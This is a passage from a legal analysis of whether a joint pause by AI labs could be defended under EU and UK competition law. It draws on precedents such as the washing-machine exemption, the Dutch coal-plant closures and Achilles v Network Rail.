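Verification is the hardest feature to reconcile with competition law. To check that labs are not training new models, someone has to see how they use their chips. A trustee could keep the details confidential and report only whether each lab was complying. But the report would be intended to assure each lab that its rivals were not training, which would remove the uncertainty that the rules on information exchange are meant to preserve. A trustee can make lawful cooperation safer, but it would only make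 an unlawful pause more effective.

A vague understanding between the labs, with no written terms, checks or penalties, would leave less evidence of an agreement, but none of them could rely on it and it might still be unlawful. It would also be harder to defend if an authority proved it, because the labs would lack their best evidence of what they were trying to do. A contract with a precise trigger and a clear end proves that the labs agreed, but it also lets them argue that they restricted competition no more than the danger required.

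## If a joint pause restricts competition by object, what defences remain?

A pause that restricts competition by object can still be defended under Article 101(3). In Super League, the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that this provision is open to any agreement that breaks Article 101(1), whether by object or by effect. Labs could also argue that their pause falls outside the prohibition altogether, either because it was a necessary part of a lawful joint project or because legislation left them no choice. Before signing an agreement, they could ask the European Commission for its opinion.

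### What the labs would have to prove

Labs that rely on Article 101(3) must meet its four conditions: efficiency gains, a fair share of the benefits for users, indispensability and no elimination of competition. They must show the first two with a "sufficient degree of probability". If the labs' evidence is strong enough to require a response and the authority gives none, a court may treat the point as proved.

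The Court does not count advantages that go only to the parties, so the labs could not rely on their savings from postponing a training run. Good intentions are not enough either. The Court said that FIFA and UEFA would have to show that their aims, such as keeping football open and merit-based, translated into "genuine, quantifiable efficiency gains" that made up for the harm to competition. Labs would similarly have to estimate the harm avoided by their safety agreement.

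Rivals rarely win an exemption for a restriction by object. One group that did had agreed to stop selling some of its products.

### Washing machines: an object restriction that the Commission exempted

In October 1997 the European association of appliance makers, known as CECED, notified the Commission of an agreement on washing machines. EU labels graded machines from A, the most energy-efficient, to G. The makers agreed to stop producing or importing categories E, F and G after 1997, and most of category D after 1999. They held about 90% of the market, and about 95% once other firms had joined. According to the European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000), the agreement would remove 1,718 of the 2,730 models available in 1995, although those categories made up only 10 to 11% of the machines sold in 1997. (The heading of the decision gives the year as 1999,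 but the European Economic and Social Committee (2004) dates it to 24 January 2000.)

The Commission classed the ban as a restriction by object. It reasoned that the agreement controlled a product characteristic on which the makers competed and reduced buyers' choice. Firms that already focused on efficient machines could be certain that the other parties would not offer less efficient ones. The same reasoning could apply to labs that agreed to withhold a capability.

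But the Commission exempted the agreement until the end of 2001. Bringing a machine up to the new standard cost its maker between €6.30 and €60, and buyers would probably pay more. Once households had replaced their old machines, washing would use about 7.5 terawatt-hours less electricity a year, compared with total use of 38 terawatt-hours in 1995. The Commission estimated that lower electricity bills would make up for the higher price within nine to 40 months. It put the benefits to society at more than seven times the extra purchase cost, and said these would have given consumers a fair share even if individual buyers had saved nothing.

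This is the labs' best precedent, because nearly a whole industry agreed not to sell certain products and the Commission allowed it. But a joint pause would differ greatly. Buyers of washing machines got a better product straight away, and anyone could measure the electricity it saved. The labs' customers would keep an older product, and their gain would be a lower chance of an event that might never have happened.

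### Coal plants: benefits that were too small

The Dutch competition authority, ACM, reached the opposite result in September 2013. Power companies had planned to close five 1980s coal plants early, as part of a national Energy Agreement between employers, unions, environmental groups and public authorities. The plants made up about 10% of Dutch generating capacity. The companies' trade association asked ACM whether the plan was compatible with Dutch and EU competition law.

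ACM's *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt* compared the plan's costs and benefits from 2016 to 2021. A research institute estimated that wholesale electricity prices would be about 0.9% higher on average, costing Dutch users €75 million a year, or €450 million in total. Lower emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles were worth about €30 million a year, or €180 million in total. ACM concluded that the benefits did not outweigh the costs.

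ACM gave almost no weight to the largest reduction, 4.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, because the EU caps these emissions through tradable permits. Other companies could use the permits that the closed plants no longer needed, so the emissions would move elsewhere. Labs would face a similar objection if customers and criminals turned to open-weight models during a pause. An authority would then ask how much of the danger the pause had removed and how much it had moved to developers that had not joined.

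ACM also refused to count savings on subsidies for wind and solar power, because the savings did not follow directly from the closures. It would not resolve uncertainty in the forecasts in the companies' favour, since they had to prove that they met the conditions. Labs would rely on forecasts much less certain than those for electricity prices.

ACM board member Henk Don acknowledged in *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market* that critics of the decision said ACM should have assessed the whole Energy Agreement and had greatly undercounted the benefits. European Law Blog's *Sustainable Competition law; Competition Law Kills Coal Closure Plan, Or Does It?* (2013) criticises ACM for never making clear whether it saw the plan as a restriction by object or by effect. ACM's analysis was informal, so it is a guide to how an authority weighs benefits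 but is not binding.

### Is an avoided catastrophe an efficiency?

Article 101(3) refers to improving the production or distribution of goods and to promoting technical or economic progress. Both precedents support reading this to include avoided harm, since the Commission and the ACM were willing in principle to count cleaner air. A model that is harder to misuse is also a better product for a customer who would be liable for the misuse. The labs would therefore have a stronger case if the pause ended with a new safeguard in every model than if it ended on a fixed date with the models unchanged.

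The harder problem is that the disaster might never happen. In *GlaxoSmithKline* (2009), the Court accepted that an exemption may depend on a forecast and that the advantages need not be certain. Labs could argue that a lower risk is a present benefit, which is why people buy insurance. They would not have to prove that a disaster was likely, only that the pause made it less likely by an amount they could defend. Expert evidence that a disaster is possible would not be enough to establish that amount.

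### Do benefits to outsiders count?

If a model helps criminals shut down a power grid, most of the victims may never have bought anything from the lab. In its washing machine decision, the Commission suggested that benefits to society could be enough to justify an agreement, but it has since taken a narrower view. In *MasterCard* (2014), the Court held that benefits to consumers in a separate market cannot by themselves make up for harm to consumers in the restricted market if the two groups are not substantially the same.

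The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors apply a similar approach to sustainability. Parties may count collective benefits if the consumers who bear the cost substantially overlap with the people who benefit, or are part of that group. For example, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe cleaner air, but shoppers who pay more for sustainable cotton probably do not live where it is grown.

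An AI pause looks more like the fuel example if the danger is an attack on electricity or hospitals in Europe, because the labs' European customers use both. But the labs could count only those customers' share of the benefit. Benefits to people outside Europe would probably count for little.

Under *Super League*, a court must also check whether a restriction by object has a favourable impact on each category of user affected. A pause on hacking capabilities might help a hospital and harm a company that sells security testing. In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), a case about lenders who shared credit records, the Court accepted that some borrowers might be worse off if the overall effect on consumers was favourable. The two judgments are not easy to reconcile, so a careful lab would prepare evidence for each group.

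### A hypothetical calculation

Imagine that four labs hold back their new models for 90 days while they build a safeguard against hacking. All the figures in this table are invented.

| What the labs have to estimate | Hypothetical figure |
|---|---|
| What EU customers lose by waiting for better models | €400 million |
| What they lose through weaker price competition | €100 million |
| Damage in the EU from one major AI-assisted attack | €50 billion |
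| Part of that damage that falls on the labs' customers | 40%, or €20 billion |
| Chance of an attack if each lab decides alone | 3% |
| Chance of an attack with the joint pause | 2% |

The pause costs customers €500 million and cuts the chance of an attack by one percentage point, which is worth €200 million to them (1% of €20 billion), so the labs fail the fair-share condition. If a court counted the damage to everyone in the EU, the benefit would be €500 million (1% of €50 billion), equal to the customers' loss. That might just be enough, since the Commission regards users as having a fair share when the overall effect on them is at least neutral.

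The labs can count only the benefits that the pause adds to the precautions each lab would have taken anyway. Comparing the pause with a world in which nobody takes precautions would overstate those benefits. If the chance of an attack in that world were 5%, the pause would appear to cut it by three points, worth €600 million to customers.

The result also depends heavily on the size of the disaster. If an attack would cause €500 billion of damage, with the same 40% falling on customers, cutting the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point would cover their loss. This helps labs that fear a catastrophe, but it makes the outcome depend on the least reliable number. ACM could rely on standard prices per kilogram of each pollutant. Nobody has a comparable price or frequency for AI disasters, so an authority could accept the labs' method and still reject their estimates.

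### Is a joint pause indispensable?

The Court requires a comparison of the agreement with the alternatives the parties could genuinely have chosen. The exemption fails if a less restrictive measure would bring the same gains. Because OpenAI and Anthropic each paused without an agreement in 2026, an authority would ask why labs could not do so again. It would also suggest less restrictive options, such as shared tests after which each lab decides for itself, or restricted access to the most dangerous functions.

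The labs would reply that none of them can sustain a pause alone for long, because of what *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* calls a "race to the bottom". The Commission is somewhat receptive to this kind of argument, since its 2023 guidelines accept that competitors may need a sustainability agreement to overcome a first-mover disadvantage. The labs would have to prove that the disadvantage was real.

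Hua and Belfield suggest relying on Article 101(3) for some forms of AI cooperation, but another of their arguments makes that defence harder to use. They call responsible development an essential competitive parameter and say that companies which fall short can suffer severe commercial harm. If that is right, competition already gives labs a reason to be careful. Europe's competition commissioner may agree, judging by the headline of Perlman (2026), *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

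The Commission's guidelines say that an agreement is generally not indispensable for a result that the law already requires of each company. Labs therefore could not justify a joint pause as a way to make one another comply with the AI Act. They would have to point to a benefit that goes beyond their legal duties.

ACM never examined whether the Dutch closures were indispensable, because it had already found the plan's benefits insufficient. It suggested that the companies look for a less restrictive way to achieve the same environmental gains, which might also reduce the effect on prices. Labs could likewise limit a pause to models with the ability that worries them, which would reduce both the restriction and customers' losses.

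### Would enough competition survive?

A large combined market share counts against the parties but does not rule out a defence. The washing machine makers had about 95% of the market, and the Commission still thought they would compete on price, brand and technical features. In Super League, the Court said that judges may consider whether an agreement closes one form of competition while leaving others open.

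The best legal argument for a short pause is that it would eliminate competition only temporarily. The Commission's 2023 guidelines say that eliminating competition for a limited period need not rule out an exemption for a sustainability agreement, provided that competition develops normally afterwards. Their example is an agreement to limit production of an unsustainable product for a time while a sustainable substitute enters the market. If the leading labs stopped releasing models for 90 days, an authority would want to know whether they then competed as before or kept consulting each other about release dates. An indefinite cap on capability would be much harder to defend, because competition would have no chance to return to normal.

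Labs could argue that a general standstill meets all four conditions of Article 101(3), but this defence would probably fail because they would struggle to produce the figures needed for the first two and because there are alternatives to a joint pause. They would have a better chance of defending a brief, narrow limit that ends once a tested safeguard is in every model.

### Could a pause be part of a lawful safety project?

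Labs could also argue that their pause was an ancillary restraint, meaning a restriction that a lawful project cannot work without. When a company sells a business, for example, the buyer may need a promise that the seller will not immediately win back its old customers. In *Remia* (1985), the Court upheld the Commission's decision to accept such a promise for four years instead of the ten the parties had agreed.

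The Court set out the modern test for ancillary restrictions in *MasterCard*, where MasterCard argued that its payment system needed a common default fee between banks. The Court held that the main operation must be neutral or positive for competition, and that the restriction must be objectively necessary to it and proportionate to its aims. A restriction is objectively necessary only if the operation would be impossible without it. MasterCard lost because its system could run without the fee. In 2024 the Court applied the same test to Booking.com's clauses that stopped hotels from offering lower prices elsewhere, and held that such clauses are in principle not ancillary to running a booking platform.

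Labs that agree only to pause have no main operation for the pause to serve, so they would first need a real joint project. Suppose four labs put unreleased models in a secure facility where each tests the others' models for two weeks. They would probably need to promise not to copy what they see, because no lab would submit a model without that promise. They might also need to promise not to alter a model during its test, because the results would otherwise describe a different model.

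A promise by all four labs not to release anything until every test is over would be harder to justify, because the facility could still test Lab A's model after Lab B had released its own. The labs might say that nobody would join without a common release date, but a court would want evidence that the project would collapse without one. The exchange of public models between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 shows that some joint testing can go ahead without a common date. If that argument failed, the labs could still argue that the restriction was indispensable under Article 101(3), where the question is whether the gains could be achieved with less restriction.

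### When the law requires a pause

The exception for conduct that legislation requires is narrow. In *Deutsche Telekom* (2010), the company argued that the German regulator had approved its prices. The Court held it responsible anyway, because it could have changed some of them. So labs could not defend an agreed release limit merely by showing that a regulator had seen it and raised no objection.

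In the French beef case, farmers' and slaughterhouse federations agreed in 2001, during the mad cow crisis, to set minimum cattle prices and limit imports. France's agriculture minister had encouraged a deal. The Commission fined the federations in 2003, and the EU courts upheld the infringement but accepted a large reduction in the fines because of the exceptional circumstances. A minister's request to join a pause might therefore reduce a lab's fine, but it would not excuse the infringement.

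A national law that ordered labs to share out release dates might protect them from fines for a time, but it would not make the arrangement lawful. In *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003), Italian law had required match producers to belong to a consortium that divided up production. As with the Bulgarian lawyers' minimum fees, that law had to give way to EU competition rules. The national competition authority could not punish the producers for past conduct that the law had required, but it could punish them if they continued after its decision to disapply the law became definitive.

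EU law does not currently require a joint pause. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what Amodei wants had already become law in Europe in August 2025. That is a fair point about testing and reporting on risks, but it does not apply to pacing. The AI Act's duties apply to each provider separately and, as Huijts notes, generally do not cover internal models, so labs could not easily interpret them as a duty to stop training.

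The voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 comes closer. Labs that sign its chapter on safety and security promise to proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. A lab that stops because its own model fails that assessment is complying with the code. But the code does not commit a second lab, whose model has passed, to stop as well, so the labs could not present a joint pause as compliance.

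Even discussing compliance can expose labs to competition law risk. The EU increasingly relies on companies to work out together how to follow its digital laws, according to a post on collective compliance on the European Law Blog. The post warns that labs' internal risk assessments and testing plans can reveal when a model will launch and what it will do. In *Banco BPN*, the Portuguese banks argued that they had to disclose some of the exchanged information anyway. The Court held that an exchange required by law cannot infringe Article 101 if it influences the market no more than compliance already does, but the Portuguese court found that the banks had gone further. Similarly, a duty to report a serious incident to the authorities does not entitle a lab to tell its competitors how long the repair will take.

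Since August 2026 the AI Act has allowed the Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If it ordered each of four labs to do so, they would not need a defence under Article 101 for obeying, but they would need one for agreeing to stay off the market after the orders ended. An order from the US government would raise a question that the Court left open in *Wood Pulp*, where the American statute permitted the producers' conduct but did not require it.

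The Dutch coal plants show that legislation can achieve what companies are not allowed to agree among themselves. According to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the parties to the Energy Agreement accepted ACM's conditions and were looking for alternatives. The government later set efficiency standards that the old plants could not meet, and all five closed. Because the owners were each obeying the law, they had no agreement to defend.

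### Does Europe have "nobody to ask"?

After Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver, Constantin wrote that Europe "has nobody to ask". Constantin is right about individual exemptions, which ended in 2004. Before then, CECED could notify its agreement and wait for a decision, though this took more than two years.

But labs can ask the Commission for informal guidance. Under a notice adopted in 2022, companies can request a letter about a new or unresolved question under Article 101. The Commission considers whether its answer would be useful to others as well as to the parties, and how important the matter is to the EU's economy. A joint pause would raise a new and important question, but the Commission will not answer hypothetical ones, so the labs would need a worked-out plan. The Commission can still refuse, and it has no deadline for replying.

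In July 2025 the Commission issued its first two letters under the notice. One concerned port terminal operators that wanted to cooperate in buying electric equipment for handling containers. The other concerned carmakers and suppliers that wanted to negotiate patent licences together. Neither group planned to hold back its own products, so the letters are of little help in predicting how the Commission would treat a pause.

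The Commission can also act quickly in an emergency. In April 2020, within weeks of the first Covid-19 lockdowns, it sent a comfort letter to Medicines for Europe, an association of generic drug makers whose members wanted to work together to increase production and prevent hospital shortages. Labs, however, would be asking to supply less.

A guidance letter would give the labs only limited protection. The Commission says that it will not, in principle, fine companies that rely on one in good faith, but the letter does not bind national authorities or courts. A customer could still sue for compensation. The labs would also have to describe their plan in detail, and the Commission could use that information in a later investigation.

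Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003 offers stronger assurance. It lets the Commission decide, where the EU's public interest requires it, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, either because it does not restrict competition or because it meets the conditions for exemption. The regulation describes this as a way to clarify the law on new types of agreement. National courts and authorities may not contradict such a decision. But the Commission acts only on its own initiative, so labs can suggest a decision but have no right to one. The Commission does not appear ever to have adopted one.

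National authorities can offer less. In *Tele2 Polska* (2011), the Court held that they may decide that they have no grounds to act, but may not formally declare that conduct complies with EU competition law. They can still give informal advice, as ACM did on the coal plants nine years after the EU abolished individual exemptions.

There is little sign that the labs have used any of these options. Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor* reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, was asked in September whether Anthropic had contacted the Commission about its pacing proposal. He said that he was not aware of any contact and that the Commission would not comment on possible bilateral talks.

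Labs that wrote to the European Commission would get a more useful answer if they asked a narrow question than if they asked for permission to slow down. They could submit a draft agreement under which each lab pauses only when its own model fails a published test, and ask how much they may tell one another about the result.

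## Would the answer be the same in the United Kingdom?

Labs that cleared a pause with the European Commission would still have to consider UK law. A separate statute has governed new agreements there since the UK left the EU's competition system at the end of 2020. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces it, and claimants can also sue before the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. The UK rule is almost a copy of Article 101, but UK judges no longer have to follow new rulings from the Court of Justice.

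### The Chapter I prohibition

The Chapter I prohibition, in section 2 of the Competition Act 1998, covers agreements between undertakings that may affect trade within the UK and have as their object or effect the prevention, restriction or distortion of competition there. Like Article 101, it lists agreements that limit or control production, technical development or investment as examples. Section 9 exempts an agreement if the parties prove that it meets the same four conditions as in Article 101(3). The Court of Appeal's *Network Rail Infrastructure v Achilles Information* (2020) sets out these provisions as they stood that year.

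At that time the prohibition covered only agreements that the parties implemented in the UK or meant to implement there. Since January 2025 it has also covered agreements implemented elsewhere that are likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on trade within the UK. If four American labs agreed in California to delay a model worldwide, they would find it hard to argue that they had not implemented the agreement in the UK.

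The UK also punishes individuals. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, people who agree that competing firms will limit or prevent supply in the UK can go to prison for up to five years. A mutual promise to hold back finished models comes close to that description, more so than a cap on training runs. People have a defence if they did not intend to conceal the arrangement from customers or from the CMA, so executives who publicly announced a pause would be much safer than those who agreed one in private.

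### Which EU rulings still count

Before 2021, section 60 of the 1998 Act required UK courts to decide cases consistently with EU case law as it developed. As Better Regulation's *Regulation 23* sets out, section 60A, which replaced section 60, still requires courts, tribunals and the CMA to act "with a view to securing that there is no inconsistency" with EU principles. This duty covers only principles the Court of Justice had laid down by the end of 2020.

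A UK court may depart even from those older principles if it thinks this appropriate in light of certain factors, including differences between UK and EU markets, new forms of economic activity, generally accepted principles of competition analysis, and later judgments of the Court of Justice. A recent EU judgment can therefore be a reason to depart from an older one, although it is not binding.

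| EU decision | Position in the UK | Consequence for the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Wouters (2002), Meca-Medina (2006) | Starting point | A public-interest defence is available under Chapter I |
| BIDS (2008) | Starting point | Good intentions do not take a limit on capacity out of the object category |
| Cartes Bancaires (2014) | Starting point | Courts must read the object category narrowly |
| Generics and Budapest Bank (2020) | Starting point | Proven benefits to competition can raise doubt about the object |
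| Commission's carmaker decision (2021) | Courts may consider it | The closest precedent on withheld capabilities carries less weight |
| Super League (2023) | Courts may consider it | The Wouters route does not close automatically |
| Tondela (2026) | Courts may consider it | The labs can cite the clubs' success but cannot insist on it |

The older rulings are enough for a UK court to treat an agreed release date as a restriction by object. In April 2025 the CMA fined ten carmakers and two trade associations nearly £78 million in total, partly because the carmakers had agreed not to advertise that their cars were more recyclable than the law required. The companies settled, so no court tested the decision, but it suggests that the CMA, like the Commission, objects when rivals agree not to compete on a quality that customers might value.

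The two systems differ mainly over the rule that Wouters is unavailable for restrictions by object. The labs' best argument that this rule does not apply in the UK starts from the Court of Justice's 2017 judgment on Bulgarian lawyers' fees, which did not confine Wouters to restrictions by effect. Because that judgment predates 2021, section 60A makes it part of a UK court's starting point. The Court of Justice's narrower reading of the judgment came in 2024, too late to bind a UK judge.

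The labs' opponents would reply that in Super League the Court traced the exclusion to its 2008 judgment on Greek motorcycle races. If that is right, the exclusion was part of EU law before the cut-off. A UK judge might not accept this, since the 2017 judgment is hard to reconcile with it, but could still adopt the exclusion under section 60A because it is now settled in the EU.

### The football agents' arbitration

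A London arbitration tribunal answered the question in *CAA Base Limited v The Football Association Limited* (2023), three weeks before the *Super League* judgment. FIFA had adopted rules that capped agents' fees and required clients to pay them over the life of a player's contract. The Football Association (FA) had to apply similar rules in England, and four agencies challenged them under the Competition Act. The arbitrators on the FA Rule K Tribunal were two former Supreme Court judges and Christopher Vajda, previously the British judge at the Court of Justice.

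The agencies argued that the Wouters principle "cannot rescue object restrictions", but the arbitrators thought that neither of the two EU cases the agencies relied on supported this. In the first, Luxembourg brewers had defended a cartel as a way to preserve commercial loyalty. The arbitrators read the rejection of that defence as a refusal to import the American rule of reason. In the second, the French beef case, the EU's lower court had called Wouters irrelevant because the facts were not comparable. The arbitrators took this to mean only that the farmers' and slaughterers' groups were not professional rule-making bodies.

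They also took the issues in a different order from the one the Court of Justice was about to prescribe. Lewis explains in *Football agents regulations* that they first found the rules capable of restricting competition, then asked whether Wouters removed the rules from the prohibition, and only then decided whether each rule restricted competition by object or by effect. If a court followed this order, labs could present their safety case before it classified the pause.

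The FA still lost on the two most important rules, the fee cap and the payment rule. According to *Victory for football agents* (2023) by Clifford Chance, the agencies' solicitors, the arbitrators held that Wouters did not cover the governing bodies' attempt to regulate prices in a "purely economic" context. They found both rules restrictive by object and by effect. The FA's *Statement on arbitration proceedings by agencies to challenge NFAR implementation* (2023) confirms that the FA would break the Competition Act by implementing either rule.

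On this reasoning, four companies that sign a contract with one another might fall outside Wouters whatever their aim, because they look more like the French slaughterhouses than a bar association. A standards body with its own rules, staff and membership would have a better claim to fall within it. The labs would also have to show that their limit regulates the safe development or use of AI, and is not simply a commercial term about when products go on sale.

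The arbitrators did not think that a private regulator has the discretion of a public authority. A court without expertise in the field may ask whether the regulator could reasonably have considered a rule necessary, but it must check that there is evidence for this. This test is more generous than the one in Tondela, which is whether any equally effective measure would restrict competition less. The difference could matter for labs because their evidence about the risk would be incomplete.

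An arbitration award binds only its parties, and a judge hearing the same argument today would know about Super League. In 2024 another panel ruled on the Premier League's requirement that clubs' deals with companies linked to their owners be at fair market value. The law firm Travers Smith reports that the panel found two restrictions by object: the exclusion of shareholder loans from the requirement, and some of the amendments that clubs had adopted that February. As the Premier League stresses, the panel accepted that underpriced or overpriced deals of this kind distort competition, and rejected Manchester City's claim that the rules had a discriminatory object. A legitimate reason for having rules did not protect the parts that favoured some clubs over others. Labs that wrote exceptions for their own products into a release limit would run the same risk.

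### Achilles v Network Rail

The most useful UK case for the labs concerns the railways. Network Rail, the state-owned company that runs most of Britain's mainline tracks, is legally responsible for safety on them. In 2011 it was fined £3 million over the badly maintained points that caused a crash at Potters Bar in 2002, killing seven people. It therefore admitted companies to its tracks only if a vetting scheme called RISQS had checked them.

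Achilles, which vets suppliers in several industries, had run RISQS and its predecessor since 1997. After an industry body gave the work to other firms in 2018, Achilles wanted to offer a competing scheme, but Network Rail would not recognise it. The rule covered about 1,500 potential suppliers in one part of the system alone, including some that worked for train companies and had no contract with Network Rail.

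In *Achilles Information Limited v Network Rail Infrastructure Limited* (2019), the Competition Appeal Tribunal held that the rule requiring suppliers to use RISQS was not a restriction by object. It observed that the rule was very different from price fixing or market sharing, and that it was part of schemes meant to ensure competence and safety. Suppliers might also have stayed with RISQS even if free to choose, because most buyers already used it. The Tribunal therefore needed evidence to know whether the rule harmed competition at all, and the object category is meant for cases where such evidence is unnecessary.

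A lab could cite the first observation, because the judges took the safety purpose into account when classifying the rule. But Network Rail did not compete with Achilles and made no commercial gain from excluding it. A pause would restrict competition between the labs themselves, and its effect on customers would be easier to foresee.

After examining the effects, the judges found that Achilles would have competed for at least some time, bringing some benefits in price and choice. Network Rail then had to justify the rule. It listed eight safety benefits, including consistent audits, less confusion and quicker sharing of safety reports. Its head of passenger and public safety warned of a "race to the bottom" if suppliers could choose the most lenient auditor. Advocates of cooperation between AI labs use the same phrase about their own industry.

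The judges accepted that the witnesses were sincere and said that they did not lightly disagree with them. They rejected the defence for several reasons:

- **Alternatives.** Network Rail could require every vetting company to meet the same standard and monitor whether it did. That would also stop suppliers from shopping for an easy audit.
- **Experience elsewhere.** Competing vetting schemes already operated in construction and in Norway's oil and gas industry.
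- **Unrealistic comparisons.** Some witnesses had imagined 15 to 20 rival schemes, when the likely number was one.
- **Late reasons.** A senior manager's letter of May 2018 had defended the rule as efficient without mentioning safety. The judges did not think that Network Rail had invented the safety argument, but the omission weakened it.

The judges asked whether the schemes' safety purposes would have been impossible to achieve without the rule, and Network Rail could not show that they would. A joint pause would face the same question, namely whether its safety purpose would be impossible to achieve if labs shared tests but made separate decisions. Labs would also need to record their safety reasons before signing, and compare the pause with what rivals would probably do without it, not with the worst they could do.

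The claim for exemption under section 9 also failed. The judges found no proof that exclusivity improved anything, and held that it would not have been indispensable even if it had. They ordered Network Rail to recognise equivalent schemes, subject to reasonable conditions that safety required. A court could similarly let AI labs keep a common test but remove the standstill attached to it.

Network Rail did not appeal against the findings on safety. It argued, among other things, that it was performing a regulatory function when it set safety rules, and so was not acting as an undertaking. *Network Rail loses appeal*, by Achilles' solicitors Fieldfisher, reports that the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal. The parties later agreed that Network Rail would pay £3,874,077 in damages, as recorded in the Competition Appeal Tribunal's order in *Achilles Information Limited v Network Rail Infrastructure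 Limited* (2022). Labs would have even less chance of succeeding with the regulatory argument, because they sell the products their safety rules would cover.

### What the CMA has said about cooperation in the public interest

The CMA's Green Agreements Guidance of October 2023 explains how competitors may work together on environmental aims. Normally, the benefits of such an agreement must make up for the harm to consumers in the market it affects. For agreements that combat climate change, the CMA lets companies count the benefits to all UK consumers.

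That exception would make a large difference to labs. In the hypothetical calculation of a 90-day pause, they broke even only if they could count the avoided damage to everybody, as the exception would allow. But the CMA justified the exception by the exceptional threat of climate change and the UK's binding commitments to reduce emissions, and the guidance does not extend it to other social aims. The labs could argue that a catastrophe caused by AI would be just as serious, but they have no equivalent of a national emissions target or an agreed price per tonne of carbon to support their figures.

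Under the guidance, companies can also discuss a planned environmental agreement with the CMA. The CMA says it will not fine them for an agreement they discussed with it if it raised no concerns and they did not withhold relevant information. Courts can still disagree, and customers can still sue. The CMA has used this procedure, for example, to advise the Fairtrade Foundation on a plan for supermarkets to make longer-term commitments to buy Fairtrade products. AI labs could approach the CMA informally, but they would not have the same published assurance against fines.

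The CMA has focused its AI work on keeping the market open. It began a review of foundation models in 2023 that produced principles such as access, choice and fair dealing, and it warned in a 2024 update about the links between the largest technology companies and AI developers. It does not appear to have published guidance on whether labs may coordinate on safety, or to have taken a position on a joint pause.

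### A minister could exempt a pause

The UK has one option with no real equivalent in EU law. Section 3(6) of the Act, reproduced in vLex's *Competition Act 1998* (1998), points to a power for the Secretary of State to exclude agreements from Chapter I, including for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". During the pandemic in 2020, the government used this power to let supermarkets coordinate, for instance on purchase limits, and to let Isle of Wight ferry companies work together on their services.

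Such an order could cover a pause after a serious AI incident, and a court would not have to classify the agreement or weigh its benefits. Ministers would decide which labs and conduct the order covered and when it ended, much as Amodei wanted Washington to do with a waiver. The labs would first have to persuade ministers that the reasons for the order were compelling and that legislation or separate safety measures would not be enough.

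A UK order would have no force in the EU, however, and after Wood Pulp a foreign exemption that permits a cartel without requiring it is no defence there. Labs usually release a model in both markets, so the Commission could still fine them for a pause that was lawful in the UK.

If the labs had to defend their agreement without an order, they would have a somewhat better argument in the UK than in the EU, because a finding of restriction by object might not prevent them from relying on Wouters. This would help most with a narrow safety rule adopted by an independent standards body. It would probably not change the result for a simple agreement not to release models before a certain date. After Achilles, a UK court that agreed to consider the safety justification would still ask why the labs could not achieve the same aim by using common tests and deciding separately.
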